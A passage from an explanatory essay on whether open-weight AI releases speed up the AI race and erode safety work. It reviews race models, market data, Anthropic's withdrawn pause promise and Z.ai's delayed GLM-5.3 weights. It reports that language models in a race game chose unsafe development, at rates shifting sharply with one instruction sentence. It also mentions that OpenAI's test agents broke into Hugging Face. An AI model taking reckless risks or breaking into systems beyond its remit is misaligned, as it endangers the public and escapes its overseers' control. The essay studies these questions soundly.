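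Some developers don't race for revenue. One reply describes a hypothetical developer that wants AI to advance more slowly but also wants to have the best open model, for the prestige or to win customers later. When a rival publishes a better one, this developer releases its next model sooner. Taylor's formula doesn't cover this case, because neither developer depends on income from the price difference between a closed model and a free one.

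Governments are a more serious exception. A government that thinks it is too far behind may spend its money elsewhere until an open model brings its researchers close enough to make the effort worthwhile. It may hardly care that free models reduce profits. One commenter suggested that governments might expect the first country with a large enough lead to win everything, in which case they would spend almost any amount to get a lead that large but would see little value in a smaller one.

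In contrast, *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* argues that states have less reason to race if the loser can steal the winner's weights, because winning is then worth less and losing is less frightening. If a state published its best model, that would have the same effect. But open models that trail the best closed ones leave the winner with part of its advantage, and they also help a state that had given up to rejoin the race.

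### Why followers give their models away

Developers also choose whether to publish with the race in mind. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, model developers who care only about how far they are ahead of their best rival, or behind it. Developer *i* ends up at position

*μᵢ* = *dᵢ* + *δᵢaᵢ* + Σ *Δⱼᵢaⱼ*

where *dᵢ* is the position it would reach on its own, and *aᵢ* is 1 if it publishes its model and 0 if it doesn't. *δᵢ* is the help it gets from outsiders when it publishes, such as corrections, improvements and easier recruitment. *Δⱼᵢ* is what it gains when another developer *j* publishes, and the sum covers all the other developers. Its utility, the quantity it tries to maximise, is

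*uᵢ* = *μᵢ* − max *μⱼ*

which is its own position minus that of its best rival. It therefore publishes if the help it gets is greater than the resulting improvement in its best rival's position. The best rival may be a different company after the release.

Suppose three developers are at positions 100, 95 and 80, and publishing a model brings any of them outside help worth 3. If the leader publishes, it moves to 103, but the second developer learns a lot from the model and moves to 101. The leader's margin falls from 5 to 2, so it keeps its model closed. If the third developer publishes, it moves to 83, while the leader learns little from the weaker model and moves only to 101. The third developer is then 18 behind instead of 20, so it publishes. Mladenovic and colleagues conclude more generally that developers far behind have more reason to publish, because their releases help the leaders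 little.

In this example, the third developer doesn't care what the second one learns. If the third developer's release moves the second from 95 to 99, the gap between the top two shrinks from 5 to 2. A follower acting sensibly in its own interests can therefore tighten the race between the leaders.

The paper also allows for partial release, such as publishing only the weights. A leader can also limit what rivals learn by giving away a smaller model, as OpenAI and Google have done. But the paper treats each developer's own progress as fixed, so it can explain who publishes but can't show whether rivals work faster in response. It measures success in scientific progress instead of money, and it doesn't test its predictions on real companies.

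Chinese laboratories fit the prediction well, since they trail the American leaders and have less computing power. Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it couldn't serve them all. Publishing the weights lets other organisations run the model on their own hardware (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Other Chinese companies have also moved towards open release. Baidu had kept its models closed but now publishes some of its best ones, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for an American government commission, describes a cycle in which wide use of Chinese models leads to improvements, which attract more users.

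Kimi K3 fits less well because it ranked third on a widely used index when it came out, according to Taboga. Leading developers can learn more from a model that close to the front. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still let a company publish the weights of such a capable model.

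The other main publishers also trail the leaders, but they have different businesses. Meta earns its money from social media, so it loses little by giving a model away. The Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) ranks Meta's open models, along with Google's and Nvidia's, behind the Chinese ones. Mistral depends much more on selling AI, and it was the only supplier of Large 4 during a three-week preview. Amazon, which published Ergo in December 2026, rents out computing power and can profit when customers run a free model on its machines. Taboga notes that Amazon's cloud business had already profited this way from open-source software it didn't own. Amazon has also invested in Anthropic and OpenAI, so Ergo competes with companies Amazon partly owns.

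Meta and Amazon are behind and also have something else to sell. Both give them a reason to publish their models, so we can't tell from their behaviour which matters more. Their example does show a gap in Taylor's argument. Free models reduce the return on training for a company that earns its money by selling access to its own models, but a company that sells computing power or advertising may gain when models become cheap, and it can keep funding training from its other profits.

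### Open release as a national strategy

China's government has reasons to support open models even if no one sells them at a profit. The Jamestown Foundation describes open models as a hedge against American bans on exporting AI computing equipment. These models also create more demand for Chinese chips and spread Chinese technical standards in poorer countries.

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on why American companies use Chinese models, after a seven-month investigation. Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) says in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that these companies used the models for customer assistance, programming and stocktaking.

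In their report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China (2026) call open release a deliberate Chinese strategy to make other countries dependent on China. They cite an instruction from China's cabinet to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap exports with close ties that make customers reluctant to leave. According to the report, state investment funds and subsidised computing help leading Chinese developers bear heavy losses. New licences already require some large users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

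This is good evidence that Beijing wants influence, but weaker evidence that open weights will make other countries dependent. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever Beijing decides, though it may need a new supplier for the next version. The chairs compare the models to Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress set aside $5 billion to remove from American networks. They argue that copies of a model are harder to trace than equipment and can take months to replace. That is a real burden, but an American company can switch to another open model without rebuilding a physical network. Taboga also warns that state support doesn't prove a particular model is cheap simply because of a subsidy, since good engineering and commercial strategy can lower prices too.

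The political response supports the objection that governments race for their own reasons. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), a press release, says investigators examined whether American companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. Its first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. In The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*, two senior House Republicans call on the president to back low-cost American models.

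Free Chinese models have therefore given American politicians a reason to support models that companies might not find profitable. But these politicians are asking for cheap models that people will adopt, which a government could provide without trying to build the most powerful AI sooner.

### How soon rivals answer a release

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, used weekly sales on OpenRouter from February 2024 to October 2026 to measure how quickly a model loses its value. After its launch period, a typical frontier model lost half its share of revenue within 12 weeks and 96% within a year. Newer models from rivals took about four-fifths of the lost share. Models probably keep their sales for longer elsewhere, because OpenRouter's customers can switch unusually easily.

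In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues use these estimates to simulate a race between two equally strong companies. The research frontier advances steadily, and each month both companies decide whether to pay for a new release that matches it or keep selling their old model. The program calculates each company's best strategy against the other's, and repeats this until neither wants to change. Zhang and colleagues also calculate how often the companies would release if they maximised their joint profit.

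| Cost of a release, as a share of yearly market revenue | Releases per company per year | Delay after the rival's release | Releases per year if they acted together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.8% | 4–6 | 1–2 months | 3–4 |
| 1–3% | no stable pattern | none given | 1.5–2 |
| 4–6% | 1.2–1.5 | 5–6 months | 1.1–1.3 |

Competition makes the simulated companies release a third to a half more often when releases are cheap, but only about 10–15% more often when they are expensive. These results suggest that competition will speed up releases less if training keeps getting more expensive relative to revenue.

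The delays in the table come from the simulation. In the actual data, Anthropic earned the most revenue in 106 of 116 weeks, and its typical frontier release came one week after a rival's. Some of that closeness could be chance. Its rivals made 22 frontier releases, or about one every five weeks, so a company releasing at random times would typically follow the latest one by three or four weeks. Anthropic's delay was noticeably shorter, but it made only eight frontier releases. Nobody can train a frontier model in a week, so the short delay could show that Anthropic held back a finished model until a rival released one, but not that the rival's release made it train a new one.

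The simulation never changes the quality of the open model, so it doesn't test whether better open models speed up releases. A separate calculation by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to testing this. The gap in ability between the best model overall and the best open one roughly halved between February 2024 and May 2026. They estimate that a narrowing of that size would raise the market share of the alternatives to the main paid models from 19% to 39%. If every closed developer then stopped improving its models, each would lose about 66% of its market share in a year, compared with 41% before the gap narrowed. The paper treats these alternatives as open models, but in the sales data they also include free trial services and many small models, so the figures may overstate the pressure from open weights.

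The paper also finds that a better rival model reduces the extra profit a company makes by improving its own. This holds if prices stay the same and the company has less than about two-thirds of the market. Better open models can thus make each improvement less rewarding while also making it more costly not to improve, much as in the example of the company with debts.

### What happened after DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3

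DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025. It solved hard problems about as well as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million tokens of input (a token is a short piece of text), while OpenAI charged $15 for o1-preview. When Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, it charged $3 for the same amount of input, close to what American companies charged for their best models. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July.

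Taboga compared how share prices moved around the two announcements. American shares fell by 1.5% each time, but the heavy losses were at different companies. In January 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia fell by 17%, apparently because investors thought AI would need fewer chips. In July 2026 Nvidia fell by 4.6%, while the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax fell by 35% and 17%. Both also publish open models and have little else to sell. Shares in larger Chinese companies with other businesses, such as Alibaba and Tencent, hardly moved. Investors seem to have thought that a strong open model mainly threatens other companies that depend on their models for income.

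Prices responded very differently to the two releases. Zhang and colleagues hoped to use R1 to study price changes, but found that the list prices of existing models barely moved. The price of a given level of ability falls by about 70% a year, almost entirely because new models offer more for the money.

Huxiu reports that American companies cut prices after Kimi K3's release. Around the end of July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of its small model, Luna, by 80% and of its middle model, Terra, by 20%. On 21 August it cut the price of its strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for three months, by a fifth for input and a third for output. Google launched Gemini 3.7 Flash at half its predecessor's price, and Anthropic cancelled a planned 50% price increase for Claude Sonnet 5.

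The timing suggests that Kimi K3 contributed. But OpenAI said its models had become cheaper to run, Anthropic said it wanted customers to have predictable costs, and the American companies were also competing with one another. Moonshot charged several times as much for Kimi K3's output as for its previous model's, and DeepSeek announced that it would raise its prices. Running an open model costs money even though downloading it is free, so the price a company can charge for a closed model also depends on what its customers would pay for hardware or for someone else to run the open one.

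Spending didn't fall after R1's release. Less than three weeks later, the four largest American cloud companies planned to invest about $325 billion during 2025, and forecasts for 2026 exceeded $500 billion. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026. Liu (2026) reports in *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* that analysts still expected demand for computing power to grow after Kimi K3. Taboga explains that people used much more AI because it became cheaper. Weekly use of the leading American companies' closed models on OpenRouter grew nearly fortyfold between January 2025 and July 2026.

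Their share of use on OpenRouter fell from 64% to 23% over the same period, but R1 is unlikely to have caused this, because the share was still 62% a year after R1's release. Nearly all of the fall came in the first half of 2026, and most of it must have happened before Kimi K3 was released.

R1 probably did influence what American companies chose to publish. Altman's "wrong side of history" remark came 11 days after R1, and OpenAI published its gpt-oss models that August. There is weaker evidence that R1 or Kimi K3 led companies to bring out closed models sooner. A few days after Kimi K3 appeared, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which took first place on the index where Kimi K3 had ranked third. But Anthropic must have begun training Opus 5 long before Kimi K3 appeared. Some commentators think that American companies keep finished models in reserve for such moments, but Taboga found no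 public evidence confirming this.

Researchers cannot easily isolate the effect of one release because there are almost no periods without releases to compare it with. A leading model on OpenRouter faces a comparable new rival more than once every two weeks. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's share of revenue typically falls by about 23% in the four weeks after such a release, but also by about 21% in four-week periods without one. Taboga makes no causal claim about the share prices either, because companies were reporting earnings at both times, and in July 2026 the war between the United States and Iran was escalating again.

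The price cuts after Kimi K3 are the best evidence for Taylor's argument, because they reduced what closed companies earned from each use of their models. Any effect on investment was too small to stop it from growing rapidly. Nobody knows how much those companies would have spent on training if R1 and Kimi K3 had stayed closed.

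## Whether tighter competition makes developers cut safety work

A company can release models faster without making them less safe, for instance by hiring more people or renting more chips. The argument against open release therefore depends on the more specific claim that a developer with rivals close behind will save time or money on safety. Economists have modelled that choice in several ways, and researchers have had people and language models play a version of it as a game. In 2026, two companies also had to make such a choice in public.

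### The leader's safety is its lead divided by enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of the worry that Bostrom later described in words. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

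Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, but thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ. Winning is then worth at most *s* − Δ to the second team, because that is the chance that its AI works. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by the value of a rival's success. The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

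*s* − Δ ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader can take precautions up to Δ/*e*, with a maximum of 1. If it took more than Δ/*e*, its rival would gain by cutting corners and winning.

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, halving the lead halves the leader's safety, and halving enmity as well restores it. Sharing technology could reduce both the lead and enmity. Armstrong and colleagues list "sharing technologies or discoveries" among the ways to reduce enmity, but they don't consider that it may also shrink the lead. In their model, openness makes the leader safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. If it halved the lead but cut enmity by only a quarter, the leader's safety would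 fall from 0.5 to 0.33.

Whether a release reduces enmity probably depends on who publishes and why. Two governments that share research as part of a joint project may come to trust each other. This effect is harder to see in the release of strong Chinese models, since American politicians responded by calling for American ones.

Under the formula, some releases should make no difference to the leader's precautions. Only the gap between the top two teams counts, so a release that moves the tenth team up to eighth place doesn't affect the leader. The leader can also lose some of its lead without cutting precautions if that lead, Δ, is greater than the enmity, *e*. With a lead of 0.9 and enmity of 0.5, it could lose almost half its lead and still take every precaution.

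### What happens when rivals know where they stand

Open release can also tell developers more about one another. Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know everyone's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know nobody's, including their own. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. A high *µ* means that skill matters more than taking risks. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 1.5 and enmity is 1:

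| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 70% |
| Only its own capability | 50% | 75% |
| Everyone's capability | 52% | 75% |

In both columns, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. A team that doesn't know how far away its rival is gets only a slightly better chance of winning by cutting safety a little. If it knows that the rival is just ahead, the same small cut can win the race for certain. The other two rows can switch order when enmity is low and skill counts for little, so that it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own.

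Adding teams raises the risk when teams know either every team's capability or none, including their own, because a crowded race leaves the leader with a smaller lead on average. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because then only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many opponents.

Rivals can measure a model thoroughly when its weights are published, but they can also test a closed model by paying to use it. Open release therefore reveals less about the present frontier than it might seem to, and nothing about models that companies have not yet released. More knowledge might even help firms keep to a slow pace. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites work by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make this harder for two firms. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that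 secrecy can get in the way of trust and agreements. Their result applies to teams that each make one decision alone, but teams trying to keep an agreement need to know whether the others are keeping it.

### When careless development spreads

The teams in that model work out their best strategy. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), developers instead copy whoever is doing well, so a way of working can spread without anyone working out that it is best. Careful developers pay for safety in every round of the race and advance at speed 1. Careless ones don't pay and advance at a higher speed, *s*, but may suffer a setback and lose everything they have earned. A third type starts out careful and then copies its rival's last move.

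Suppose careless developers are 1.5 times as fast, and the prize for finishing first is so large that other income hardly matters. Set the prize at 100 over the time a careful developer needs to finish. A careless developer takes two-thirds as long, so it earns at a rate of 150 over the same period if it avoids a setback. The paper's payoffs then come to roughly this:

| Chance of a setback | Both careful | Careless, against a careful rival | Careful, against a careless rival | Both careless |
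|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 120 | 0 | 60 |
| 60% | 50 | 60 | 0 | 30 |
| 90% | 50 | 15 | 0 | 7.5 |

At 60%, the developers are in the same trap as the two firms in the first section's invented race. At 90%, care spreads. It earns 35 more than carelessness against a careful rival and only 7.5 less against a careless one. At 20%, carelessness spreads, and both developers earn more than if both took care.

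Two careful developers do better than two careless ones if the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/*s*, but care spreads through the population only if that chance is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). With *s* at 1.5, these limits are 33% and 78%, and the trap is the range between them. Han and colleagues recommend regulation inside this range and warn that it would be pointless or harmful outside it. But they count only the developers' own earnings. If a setback also harmed the public, people who neither build nor sell AI could lose a great deal from a 20% chance of one, which the developers find acceptable.

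The trap widens when more developers take part, for much the same reason that Bostrom feared a crowded race. If open release adds serious competitors, this model supports the case against it.

The results change when the prize is far away. Developers then depend mainly on what they earn in each round, and careful ones usually prevail unless setbacks and getting caught are both unlikely. Free AI models reduce what developers earn from present products, which could give them more reason to think only about the final prize if it stays as valuable as before. But outsiders can inspect open weights, so they may catch careless work more often. In the model, a careless developer caught in one round loses only that round's earnings, so inspection does little to discourage carelessness when the prize is large and near.

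### The race as a game for people and language models

These models rest on assumptions about how developers behave. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* had people play developers in a game, and Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues gave the same game to language models in August 2026 (*Humans Are More Diverse*).

In each round of a race, two players choose between safe development, which moves them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moves them forward 1.5 steps. A player who develops safely earns 1 point that round if the other does too, and 0.6 if the other develops unsafely. A player who develops unsafely earns 2.4 points against a safe opponent and 2 against an unsafe one. The race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever is ahead at the end wins 100 points, and the players split the prize if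 they are level.

Only the winner then risks losing everything, including the points from earlier rounds. The chance of this is the share of rounds in which the winner chose the unsafe option, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

In a race of nine rounds, the average length, with a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always choose safe get 59 points each, and two who always choose unsafe get about 7. But a player who chooses unsafe once against an always-safe opponent has a 90% chance of winning the whole prize and can expect about 99 points. The game therefore strongly rewards being slightly less careful than one's rival. When the maximum risk is 10%, two always-unsafe players do slightly better than two always-safe ones, with 61 points each.

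The researchers had predicted that people would choose unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but they found no significant difference. A separate test of each person's attitude to risk also failed to predict what that person would do in the race. The most reliable predictor was the opponent's last move. The effect of falling behind, which gives the experiment its title, is less certain. Being further ahead made people more likely to choose safe if both players had chosen safe in the previous round, but this effect was statistically significant in only one version of the analysis. The effect disappeared when the player had just chosen unsafe.

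If the effect is real, it complicates the case against openness. A release that narrows the gap might make the leader less careful, as Armstrong and colleagues predict, but the follower more careful, because it is not as far behind.

Language models differed from people and from one another. Over the first five rounds, they chose unsafe development this often:

| Player | Share of unsafe choices |
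|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

Comparing averages misses much of the difference between people and models. Pham and colleagues sorted the players' moves into eleven common patterns and found that people used all of them, while every run of Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, which is also the strategy that earns an evenly matched pair the most points. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average but hardly responded to its opponent's last move, which was the best predictor of what people did.

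Instructions had a much larger effect. When told that its company's chief executive was very willing to take risks, a model made unsafe choices 50 to 98 percentage points more often than when told the executive was very cautious. A company that let an AI agent make such decisions could therefore greatly change the agent's behaviour by changing one sentence in its instructions.

It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. The researchers' detailed comprehension test covered a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. Larger models may do better, but the researchers don't treat any model's moves as proof of a strategy.

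Neither study provides much evidence about the effect of tighter competition, because nearly all the races had two players and the same prize. Pham and colleagues ran some races with three, four and five copies of the same model. GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%, so neither model's rate rose steadily with the number of players. But the points available in each round also changed with the number of players, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size.

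### How much of the hurry comes from wanting to be first

Safety research takes time as well as money, so developers can make AI more dangerous by moving faster while devoting the same share of their resources to safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models the choice of how fast to move. Three laboratories start with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and race to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each puts 5% of its computing power into safety research and decides how much to put into making its models more capable. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so the laboratories usually have more of it by the time they reach each new level of capability if they move more slowly.

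Each of the three laboratories has three reasons to hurry. Money earned sooner is worth more than money earned later. A catastrophe would destroy all three laboratories' future profits, but each considers only its own loss. A laboratory that finishes before its rivals also has a better chance of winning a large commercial prize.

The paper expresses the strength of these motives as the reduction in risk that would persuade a laboratory to accept one more month's delay. It measures this in percentage points of hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. With *N* laboratories, a monthly discount rate *r*, a prize worth a share *π* of the industry's final value, and odds of winning that improve with each month's head start at a rate *κ*, the required reduction is

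*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

In the paper's main example, *N* is 3, *r* is 0.25%, *κ* is 0.075 and *π* is 0.5. A laboratory then demands a reduction of about 8.3 points. Impatience accounts for 0.25 of these, ignoring the others' losses for another 0.5, and the prize for the remaining 7.5. If the laboratories chose a common pace to maximise their joint profit, they would accept a month's delay for a reduction of only 0.25 points. The results are far apart:

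| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| They follow a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the prize for speed therefore closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and a common rule. But the motives reinforce each other, so the prize's share of the gap depends on which motive is removed first. If each laboratory first had to count the full damage from its own research, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 33%, and removing the prize would then close only 39% of the gap. The two estimates average 65%. That average falls to 44% if racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

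These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and aren't measurements of real companies. The paper assumes that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, and sets *κ* to produce that result. The model then attributes to the prize whatever impatience and disregard for others can't explain. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model is better evidence of how the motives interact than of how strong they are.

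Rules that require more safety work can lose part of their benefit if laboratories respond by racing harder. According to one result, if three laboratories each had to spend 25% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, they would raise the share they spend on capability from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would still fall, but only to 54%, compared with 4% if they spent the same on safety and kept to a common pace.

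More laboratories also make the race faster in this model. With two laboratories, each accepts a month's delay only if risk falls by at least 5.0 points, and with four, that threshold rises to 10.6. This assumes that the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of laboratories. If each new laboratory adds its own danger, each may slow down, but the total risk still rises in the paper's examples.

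The paper's result on openness seems to contradict Bostrom. If every laboratory immediately publishes all its findings about capability, they slow down to the pace of the common rule. None can get ahead, so speed doesn't help anyone win the prize. Each laboratory's research also brings the whole industry closer to danger, so the laboratory has to weigh all the risk it adds. But in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, safety falls to zero when no one has a lead and there is any enmity between competitors.

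The difference arises because Armstrong and colleagues assume that an equally capable team can still finish first by skipping precautions, while *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes that, with complete openness, everyone finishes together whatever any one laboratory does. That requires rivals to share the last step too, including anything one of them learns by skipping its tests. Bostrom worried about a project that publishes its early work and then stops sharing, and nothing in the second model rules out such a project racing at the end.

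Existing releases are far from completely open. The paper notes that they arrive late and that laboratories keep some research private. Both practices bring back part of the race for the prize. The paper also leaves out foreign rivals. Most developers who publish are behind the leaders, so their releases can help rivals catch up without removing the leaders' reward for staying ahead.

### When customers pay for safety

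*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives a more favourable picture of competition. In its setting, one company supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. When the chatbot does something harmful, for example by giving a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency faces fines or a damaged reputation. Both the supplier and the agencies can reduce accidents by collecting more data for safety training.

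In Tsoy's model, competing agencies generally invest more in safety than they would if they maximised their joint profit, which is the opposite of the race to the bottom. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others, so part of its gain is their loss. If five agencies sell moderately similar services (0.5 on a scale where 1 means identical), Tsoy's formulas imply that an agency that reduces its own accident costs gains about 2.3 times as much as the industry as a whole.

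Fiercer competition doesn't always increase safety work, because it also leaves each agency with less business to protect. In the same example, if accidents fall in inverse proportion to the amount of safety data and the supplier collects none, each of five agencies would collect about 17% less data than each of two would. The supplier may also invest too little, because the agencies keep part of the benefit and the fees it charges don't fully make up for this.

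Tsoy's model has only one supplier and no free alternative, but we can use it to guess what would happen with open weights. The supplier invests in safety because a safer model earns higher fees. A developer that gives its model away loses that motive, though it may have others. The agencies would then do more of the safety training themselves, at least up to the level that is worthwhile for them. Users who don't suffer from the accidents they cause would have less reason to do this training, and those who want to do harm would have none.

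Tsoy's conclusion is more hopeful than that of the race models mainly because the accidents are different. An agency suffers from its own chatbot's mistakes soon after they happen, and customers can go elsewhere. Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. A disaster that destroyed the whole market would leave no customers to reward a careful company. We should therefore expect competition to improve the kinds of safety that buyers notice, such as reliability and politeness, more than precautions against rare disasters that would mostly hurt other people.

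### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic had promised since 2023 to stop development and release if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). It hoped other developers would follow in a "race to the top". Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months.

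On 24 February 2026 the company replaced this promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and the company no longer commits to taking the industry-wide measures on its own. It cites a collective-action problem: if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful companies would determine how fast the field moved, and careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research.

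The announcement gives other reasons too. It says that tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. It also says that governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, and that one company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest protections alone, such as security against the most capable states. Executives and spokespeople put more emphasis on rivals. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

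This is unusually direct evidence that competition can weaken a safety commitment, because the company itself says so, but it doesn't show that Anthropic reduced its safety work. The policy says the situation it describes "has not yet arisen", so Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had to choose between pausing and keeping up. It kept its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons and added public risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Still, a promise to pause is most useful when it is hard to keep, and *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outside observers think the company broke its word.

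Anthropic's argument also resembles enmity in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. The company believes it would be worse for less careful developers to lead, so it sees falling behind as dangerous. If several developers believe the same about one another, each has a principled reason not to stop.

In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, pausing alone reduces the risk of catastrophe rather than backfiring. If one of the three laboratories almost stopped its capability research, the other two would cut theirs from 50% of their computing power to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%. That is only 27% of the improvement from a common rule. However, the model assumes that all laboratories are equally careful and leaves out any benefit from a frontier company's influence on the others, which is the main thing Anthropic fears losing.

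Anthropic says it will still try to follow its stricter recommendations when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing so. This resembles the third type of developer in Han and colleagues' model, which starts out careful and then copies its rival. When the prize is near, adding this type doesn't make care more likely to spread. When the prize is far away and careless developers are rarely caught, this type resists them better than developers who are always careful. So the value of Anthropic's conditional promise may depend on how soon the company thinks someone will win.

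The case provides little evidence about openness, because the announcement doesn't mention open models and the strongest competitors were other closed laboratories. Anthropic might have made the same decision even if nobody had ever published weights.

### Z.ai delays its weights

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai decided to hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks after finding that the model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company wanted time to test the model and strengthen its controls, and gave selected security partners early access in controlled environments. Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, states that the model's cyber ability "developed faster than we expected".

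The surprise was only partial, because Z.ai had deliberately trained the model on security tasks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the results of two tests that Z.ai ran itself. The model scored 84.5% on finding flaws, slightly above the best closed models. It scored 54.4% on exploiting them, more than twice its predecessor's score but well below the 78% of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to the launch and warned that open models with such skills could "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells closed models, and its own test agents had broken into Hugging Face a few weeks earlier. Tests of another open model, Kimi K3, were more reassuring. In July, American and British government institutes had tried it on 41 exploitation tasks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the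 target, while the best closed models did so on 20 tasks on average with their safeguards off. But the newer GLM-5.3 scored much higher than Kimi K3 on Z.ai's exploitation test, so the institutes' results don't settle how dangerous GLM-5.3 was.

Z.ai published the weights of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, while the full model's weights were still pending. Its page for the full model now describes GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weights model for coding. Z.ai acknowledged that once the weights were public, it would have no control over how people changed or used them. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, require organisations to register before using their models that are best at hacking, and can keep that requirement for as long as they like.

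Z.ai's delay shows that strong competition doesn't always prevent a developer from stopping to check. Z.ai was level with Moonshot AI among open developers and could have tried to win users by publishing at once. It may have been more careful because published weights can't be withdrawn.

But waiting cost Z.ai little. Customers could already pay to use GLM-5.3 through its own service, from $18 a month, and nobody else could offer the model for less during those two weeks. Announcing that a model is too good at hacking to release immediately is also good publicity. Z.ai would have lost income if it had postponed the service as well as the weights, as a closed laboratory would if it postponed a whole model. The episode therefore shows that a competitive developer can delay releasing weights for a short review while it goes on selling the model. It does not show whether Z.ai would have kept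 the weights back for six months if the review had found a fault that took that long to fix.

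## Whether selection among AI systems favours harmful ones

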